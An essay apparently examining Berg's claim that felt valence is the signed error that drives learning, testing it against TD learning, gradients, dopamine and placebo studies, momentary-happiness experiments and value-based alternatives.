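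Berg's main argument is that learning requires directional evaluation. Suppose a network's loss, which measures how far its output is from the target, is 0.3. That number alone doesn't indicate whether any weight should go up or down. The network also needs the gradient, which has a sign for each weight. He concludes that this direction is the same property as the feeling of better or worse.

Someone could accept that learning needs signed evaluation but ask why that evaluation must be felt. Berg answers with an inference to the best explanation. People once thought heat and molecular motion were different things that occurred together, until it became simpler to treat them as the same thing. Signed evaluation and felt valence both come in positive and negative forms, vary in strength, relate to goals and drive learning. Berg thinks we should treat them as the same thing too, unless some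 observation forces us to separate them. He adds that signed evaluation without feeling is incoherent, because a system that registers an outcome as bad and learns to avoid it already has negative valence, and the feeling is not something extra that it could lack.

The comparison with heat is weaker than it looks. Molecular motion explains why a heated gas presses harder on its container and why a hot spoon warms cold water, but the arithmetic of an error does not explain why the error should feel like anything. Berg identifies a shared structure, and a ship's autopilot that learns how hard to turn the rudder has that structure too. Its deviation from course has a sign, a size and a relation to a goal, and it drives learning, yet whether the autopilot feels anything is the question in dispute.

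There is also evidence that evaluation can occur without feeling. In experiments that Pober describes, faces shown too briefly to notice changed how much people drank but not how they said they felt. Berg could reply that this evaluation guided drinking rather than learning, or that the participants had feelings they couldn't report. But the second reply would weaken his own evidence, much of which consists of people's reports of pain and happiness.

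### Whether learning needs a sign

A learner doesn't have to calculate a signed error. The averaging form of the temporal-difference update moves a prediction of 0.4 towards a target of 0.65 using only positive numbers. An evolution strategy could also train Berg's network without a gradient, by favouring a variant with a loss of 0.28 over one with a loss of 0.32.

The best reply is that direction is still involved. The prediction rises because the target is above it, and finding that 0.28 is less than 0.32 shows which way is better. This seems right, but it changes what valence is supposed to be identical to. In the averaging learner, no variable ever has the value +0.25. If the feeling is the *relation* between 0.4 and 0.65, Berg has to accept errors that the system never calculates. If it is the *change* in the prediction, its size is 0.025 and depends on the learning rate as well. Doubling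 the learning rate would then double the feeling, although the outcome was no better. The relation is the more plausible choice, and it means that Berg's thesis applies to implicit errors as much as explicit ones.

### What the sign of a gradient means

Berg counts both the TD error and the gradient as evaluation, but their signs mean different things. For example, a network might have one input of 1, one weight of 0.4 and a loss equal to half the squared error.

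| Input | Weight | Output | Target | Loss | Gradient | Change to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.03125 | −0.25 | Up |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.03125 | +0.25 | Down |
| −1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.03125 | +0.25 | Down |

The network's error is the same size in every row, so no outcome is better for it than another, yet the gradient's sign varies. It differs even between the top and bottom rows, which have the same output and target and vary only in how the network codes its input. The sign indicates which way to move a weight, not whether the network is doing well.

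Berg's best reply is to look at the loss instead, since any loss above zero means that the network fell short. He concludes from this that training a modern AI system may be a mostly negative experience for the system across billions of updates, because each update is computed from what it got wrong. But subtracting 1 from every loss in the table would make all the losses negative without changing the gradients or the learning. On a theory that identifies feeling with what drives learning, a change that doesn't affect learning shouldn't turn bad experiences into good ones.

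One could treat a perfect output as the natural zero, so that any error is bad, or one could base valence on whether the error is shrinking. Berg cites two proposals of the second kind. Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli identified valence with the rate at which free energy, a quantity related to prediction error, is falling, and Sander Van de Cruys identified it with the rate of change of prediction error. In the top row of the table, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.425 and the loss falls to about 0.0253. Successful training mostly reduces the loss, so it would be predominantly positive on the second view but negative on the first, even though both base valence on error.

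The TD error is a better candidate than the gradient because, when the predicted quantity is reward, a positive δ means things went better than predicted. But the goodness comes from the reward, not from the error itself. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* contrasts gambling tasks, where unexpected rewards make people happier, with perceptual tasks, where successful prediction goes with positive feeling.

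### A penalty that the learner fully expects

Berg grants that an agent can expect a large penalty, receive it and feel bad. If the agent expects to lose 1 and does lose 1, with nothing further to come, its prediction error is δ = −1 + 0 − (−1) = 0. Since the agent can feel bad when δ is zero, valence can't be δ.

Berg's reply relies on the phrase "goal-relative". If the agent's goal was to lose nothing, it missed the goal by 1, however well it predicted the loss. That would explain why the loss feels bad, but a TD learner doesn't learn from this difference. Its update uses δ, which is 0, so its prediction doesn't change. What the agent feels would then differ from what it learns from, contrary to Berg's thesis that they are the same thing. The reply works better for a learner like REINFORCE without a baseline, which multiplies its updates by the raw reward and so would learn from the −1.

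A defender could also say that the error came earlier, when a cue first signaled the penalty and the predicted value dropped from 0 to −1, giving a δ of −1. This might explain the dread in a dentist's waiting room, but it doesn't explain why the drilling still hurts when it happens exactly as expected.

Placebo experiments create a similar problem, although Berg considers them perhaps his cleanest evidence. Ulrike Bingel and colleagues kept constant both the heat applied to people's skin and the concentration of remifentanil, an opioid painkiller. Expecting relief doubled the drug's benefit, and expecting the pain to get worse abolished it. Expectation clearly affects pain, but if pain were the gap between what people expect and what they get, those who expected relief should have found the same heat worse. Suppose heat that normally feels like a 6 out of 10 feels like a 4 to someone who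 expects a 2. That person is in less pain than someone who expected a 6 and got it, even though only the first person felt more pain than expected.

Berg suggests that such expectations set a new reference point for evaluation. A more comfortable reference point should also make the heat seem worse, unless the expectation also changes how the brain registers the heat. If it does, the experiment supports the claim that expectation affects pain, but it doesn't show that pain is an error.

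### Thermostats, frozen weights and training

According to Berg, a thermostat feels nothing because it doesn't learn. It evaluates the temperature against a set point, but an engineer fixed its responses in advance, and he thinks feeling is the signal that drives learning. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Does Learning Require Feeling?*, he applies the same test to a camera drone that dodges trees but keeps getting caught in the smaller ones. He doesn't think the drone is conscious in use, but he might think it was conscious during training if engineers used machine learning. He accepts that a simple reinforcement learning algorithm is conscious while it trains.

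Excluding the thermostat undercuts Berg's claim that signed evaluation without feeling is incoherent, since he thinks the thermostat has exactly that. He would need to explain why adding an update produces feeling. The maze agent that receives its own δ turns back when it reaches a blocked corridor. With a learning rate of zero and no other way to learn, it would calculate the same errors and could still turn back, but on Berg's view it would feel nothing, whereas a learning rate of one in a million would be enough for it to feel. Berg can reply that feeling comes in degrees, and that a network with frozen weights still learns if it adapts within its activations, as large language models do. But a person may still feel pain from a toothache on its tenth day without learning anything from it.

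The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised a different objection. He said feelings may have evolved because they helped animals learn, but an optimizer will change a model's weights whether or not the model feels anything. Berg answered with the comparison to heat. If the identity holds, learning without feeling is as impossible as molecular motion without heat. But someone who doubts the identity has no reason to accept this, and Berg conceded that the argument becomes somewhat circular.

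Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, raises a problem about timing. He proposes that a valenced experience picks out something current or imagined, such as an action or a stimulus, and motivates the system to continue or stop it, or to pursue or avoid it. In ordinary training, the reward arrives and changes the weights only after the network has processed an input. Because the reward doesn't affect how the network processed that input, it can't be part of an experience in which the network evaluates the input. This argument assumes that the experience would have to occur during processing. Berg could instead say that it occurs during the update, but then its subject would presumably be the network together with its training program.

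Butlin also thinks a conscious system might have valenced experiences without any learning. His example is the value network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. During a game, this network evaluates positions that might arise, and its evaluations change which moves the program is likely to make. It needs no reward signal to do this. Berg's test excludes a value network with fixed weights unless it learns in some other way, while Butlin takes it seriously as a candidate. They disagree about whether to look for valence in how a system corrects its predictions or in how it uses its evaluations.

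### Pleasure without dopamine

Dopamine provides the best-known test of whether pleasure depends on a reward prediction error. In 1998, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson reported experiments on rats that had lost up to 99% of the dopamine in brain areas important for reward. Such rats stop seeking food and will starve unless fed. The researchers put sugar water or bitter quinine into the rats' mouths and recorded their facial reactions. Rats normally lick after sugar and gape after quinine, and the dopamine-depleted rats did the same. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste paired with illness.

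Berridge and Robinson call what the rats had lost "wanting" and what they had kept "liking". If sugar were pleasant because of the dopamine error, the signs of pleasure should have disappeared along with that error. The result counts strongly against the dopamine error as the basis of this kind of pleasure. It doesn't rule out other errors, since the rats that learned a new dislike presumably used some other signal to learn it. The rats' facial expressions are also only indirect evidence of feeling.

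Berg replies that there are two kinds of evaluation, each with its own kind of feeling. Dopamine underlies the pull towards a reward, and opioid systems underlie the pleasure of consuming it. He leaves open whether that pleasure involves a comparison with a goal or is a more primitive assessment of the taste. This is a large concession, because the pleasure of a sweet taste is about as clear a case of valence as there is. If it involves no comparison, valence in general can't be an error.

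Thomas (2025), in *Qualia Optimization*, makes a more cautious claim than Berg. If reinforcement learning agents have experiences, and if similar functional states feel similar, then positive TD errors could feel like whatever raised dopamine feels like in people. Evidence from rats suggests this feeling might be closer to craving than to enjoyment.

Dopamine in people doesn't seem to carry just a single error. In *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value*, Kishida and Sands describe direct measurements of dopamine while people bet part of their money on a simulated stock market. When people had bet nearly everything, dopamine followed the reward prediction error. When they had bet little, the response shrank or even reversed, as if a gain also counted as a missed chance to win more. Kishida and Sands say dopamine alone obviously can't explain all the complexities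 of feeling, and they propose a parallel system for learning from bad outcomes.

### Learning from rewards that people can barely see

If people can learn from a reward without feeling anything about it, an error that drives learning need not be felt. *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* is relevant to this debate, but its experiment hid the cues rather than the rewards. The cues were abstract symbols that appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds among scrambled images. The 20 participants could tell the symbols apart only 48% of the time, no better than chance, yet they learned to respond to them. Since they knew whether they had won, they could still have had feelings about the outcomes.

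*How the Level of Reward Awareness Changes the Computational and Electrophysiological Signatures* (2018) made the reward hard to see. Participants still learned from the outcomes, but less, and they became more likely to repeat their earlier choices. A reward that is hard to see may still be partly visible, so the result shows only that learning survives reduced awareness.

*How Does Awareness Modulate Goal-Directed and Stimulus-Driven Shifts of Attention* reports another experiment, which paired symbols with masked coins shown for 16 milliseconds. All the participants said afterwards that they had seen only the mask, but symbols that had come with a valuable coin later drew their attention. In a follow-up test, participants detected 59% of the coins, which didn't differ significantly from 50%. But they were also right on 83% of the trials without a coin, so they reported a coin on only about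 17% of those trials. This gap suggests that some of them could see the coins, at least in the follow-up, when they knew what to look for.

Several results point the other way. In *Pupil Dilation and the Slow Wave ERP Reflect Surprise about Choice Outcome*, people saw the word "correct" or "error" after each decision. When the word was visible, their pupils and a slow brain wave responded to how surprising it was, given how confident they had been. When a mask hid the word, this response disappeared, though there was weak evidence that the brain still registered whether the answer was right. People's hearts slow more after bad feedback than after good, but *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* did not find this effect when participants were unaware of the stimulus. Awareness may matter more for comparing an outcome with an expectation than for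 registering the outcome.

Rewards that people don't notice can affect effort. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* reviews a study in which former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they couldn't feel them. But the participants in such studies already had instructions, and it is unknown whether they would have learned the task from these rewards alone. Together, the experiments make unfelt learning likely but don't prove it, because none of them could rule out that the participants had feelings they couldn't report.

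### Momentary happiness

The best evidence for a link between error and feeling comes from gambling tasks. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014), 26 people chose 150 times between a certain amount of money and a gamble while a scanner recorded their brain activity. After every two or three choices, they used a slider to answer "How happy are you right now?" They won money on average but were no happier at the end (54 out of 100) than at the beginning (60).

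The researchers explained the ratings with a weighted sum of three quantities from each trial:

happiness = baseline + w₁ × certain reward + w₂ × expected value of the gamble + w₃ × reward prediction error

Each trial counts for less as later ones follow. With the average forgetting factor of 0.61, a pound won five trials ago has about 8% (0.61⁵) of the effect of one just won. The model explained 47% of the variation in the ratings on average. All three weights were positive, and the pattern held in a phone version of the game with 18,420 players. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, lists a preregistered replication from 2021 that mostly confirmed the results.

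Berg cites this study to support his thesis, but prediction error is only one of the three terms. Guaranteed rewards made people happier even though what they would receive didn't surprise them. In a version of the task that hid some outcomes, a good gamble made people happier even when they didn't learn whether they had won.

A defender can reasonably reply that these are TD errors as well. When a gamble worth 50p on average appears, the predicted value rises by 50p, and when the player wins £1, it rises by another 50p. The two errors add up to the £1, so if every TD error affected happiness equally, the expectation would cancel out and only the money would matter. But in the experiments, the error at the outcome affected happiness more than the expected value did. So the defender has to add that errors at the offer affect happiness less, perhaps because they have had longer to fade.

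The brain scans are harder to reconcile with the claim that happiness is the error itself. During choices and outcomes, activity in the ventral striatum, which receives signals from dopamine neurons, predicted later happiness ratings. While people were considering how happy they were, their ratings were related to activity in the right anterior insula but not in the ventral striatum. A test of whether striatal activity accounted for the link between events and happiness also failed to reach significance. Brain scans can miss a signal, but the simplest interpretation is that the error helps to produce happiness that outlasts it.

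Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the effect of learning on happiness from the effect of winnings. In their study, 75 people repeatedly chose between two racing cars. They could see how many points each car would earn if it won, but had to learn how often it won. If someone thinks a car has an 80% chance of winning and it wins, the error in the predicted chance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whether the prize is 10 points or 50. The reward prediction error is 2 points for the smaller prize and 10 for the larger one. Only the error in the predicted chance was useful for learning, and it explained happiness better than the reward prediction error did (50% of the variation against 38%, when one of the cars was consistently better).

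Berg would predict this result, but not two others. First, people who adjusted their predictions more strongly after an error were not the people whose happiness depended more on errors. Second, a model that used only past wins and losses, with no predictions, explained happiness about as well as the best error model. It explained 57% of the variation against 58% when the better car stayed the same, and 63% against 62% when the better car kept changing. On this evidence, people might be happy because they have recently won rather than because they have won more often than they predicted.

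Slides from the Max Planck UCL Centre describe an experiment with 30 people in which L-DOPA, a drug that boosts dopamine, increased their happiness after small rewards. According to Blain and Rutledge, the drug raised it to about the level that larger rewards produced. So dopamine probably affects happiness, but it may be one cause among several. The same limit applies to Berg's proposed test for AI systems, which reverses the sign of the internal evaluation to see whether learning and reported feelings reverse together. Even if they did, the error might only be a common cause of both.

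### Valence as represented value

If valence represents how good something is, as evaluativists hold, the difficult cases are easier to explain. The expected penalty is bad because the agent represents it as bad, even though it is no surprise. Cold water is pleasant to someone who is overheated and unpleasant to someone who is freezing because it is good for one body and bad for the other. Berg uses this example to show that valence depends on goals, but the example doesn't require a wrong prediction. A rat without dopamine can still represent sugar as good.

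This view also fits the idea that feelings have prediction errors of their own. *Hidden Reward* points out that people can report both how they expect to feel and how they end up feeling, and that the difference helps explain behaviour that the money or food involved doesn't fully explain. A brain must already have the feeling to compare it with the expectation, so the feeling can't be the difference between them.

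"Value" needs a more exact meaning, though. The value function V(s) forecasts future reward, so grinding coffee beans can have a high value without being enjoyable. The better candidate is an assessment of what is happening or being imagined now, which is closer to the reward than to the forecast. Butlin similarly thinks the action values a network outputs just before it acts are more like feelings of motivation than valenced experiences, because they are the result of evaluation and not an input to further thought.

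Value also lacks a natural zero, which is the best argument for error over value. Suppose a programmer adds 1 to every reward in a task that never ends. With a discount rate of 0.9, every state's value rises by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A state worth −5 is now worth +5, although the best course of action hasn't changed. The TD error doesn't change either, because the target rises by 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the prediction also rises by 10. The sign of δ is therefore meaningful in a way that the sign of V(s) isn't. A defender of value can define the zero by behaviour, as Butlin's conditions suggest. A state would be positive if it led the system to continue or pursue something, and negative if it led the system to stop or avoid it.

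This view needs the explicit, current token of value that evaluativism requires, but it doesn't need error to be represented explicitly, implicitly or tacitly. Berg's experiments with small reinforcement learning agents, which he describes in the Cognitive Revolution interview, fit this view well. He found that the agents' activations change abruptly as they approach danger and gradually as they approach a goal, or the reverse, depending on whether the learning method estimates values or adjusts actions directly. These differences are in how the networks represent good and bad places rather than errors.

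### Valence as a running summary

Moods last longer than single errors. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* proposes that mood depends on the cumulative impact of unexpected outcomes. A running summary of errors could be useful, because an animal that finds more fruit than it predicted on several trees has reason to expect more from trees it hasn't visited yet. The table compares this idea with the alternatives over three outcomes. In the table, the summary is 0.6 times its old value plus the latest error.

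| Expected | Received | Error | Running summary | Value of what was received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.22 | 0.6 |

After the outcome that matched the prediction, the error is zero but the summary is still positive. Similarly, participants in the gambling study were still happy when the striatal signal no longer tracked their ratings. The last outcome is good in itself but disappointing, and only its value is positive. Someone who gets a smaller bonus than they hoped might be both pleased and disappointed, so perhaps value and summary describe different feelings.

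A summary of errors needs to last from one outcome to the next, and the obvious way to store it is in an explicit variable that the system keeps updating. The individual errors can disappear once they have contributed to it. The system might not even need to calculate them. If it kept a fast average of recent rewards and a slow average of its usual ones, and these stood at 0.7 and 0.5, the difference would show that recent rewards had been better than usual. The summary would be implicit in the two stored numbers until some process compared them. It could also be tacit, if a run of good outcomes made the system more likely to explore without any part of it recording how good they had been.

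The racing experiment fits poorly with the idea that mood is a summary designed for learning. When the better car kept changing, people relied more on recent results, and their average learning rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47. A well-designed summary should also have covered fewer past results, since older ones had become less informative. But the forgetting factor for happiness stayed about the same (0.59 and 0.63).

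The summary view also fits brief pains and pleasures poorly. A stubbed toe at the end of a wonderful day hurts at once, even if the average is still positive.
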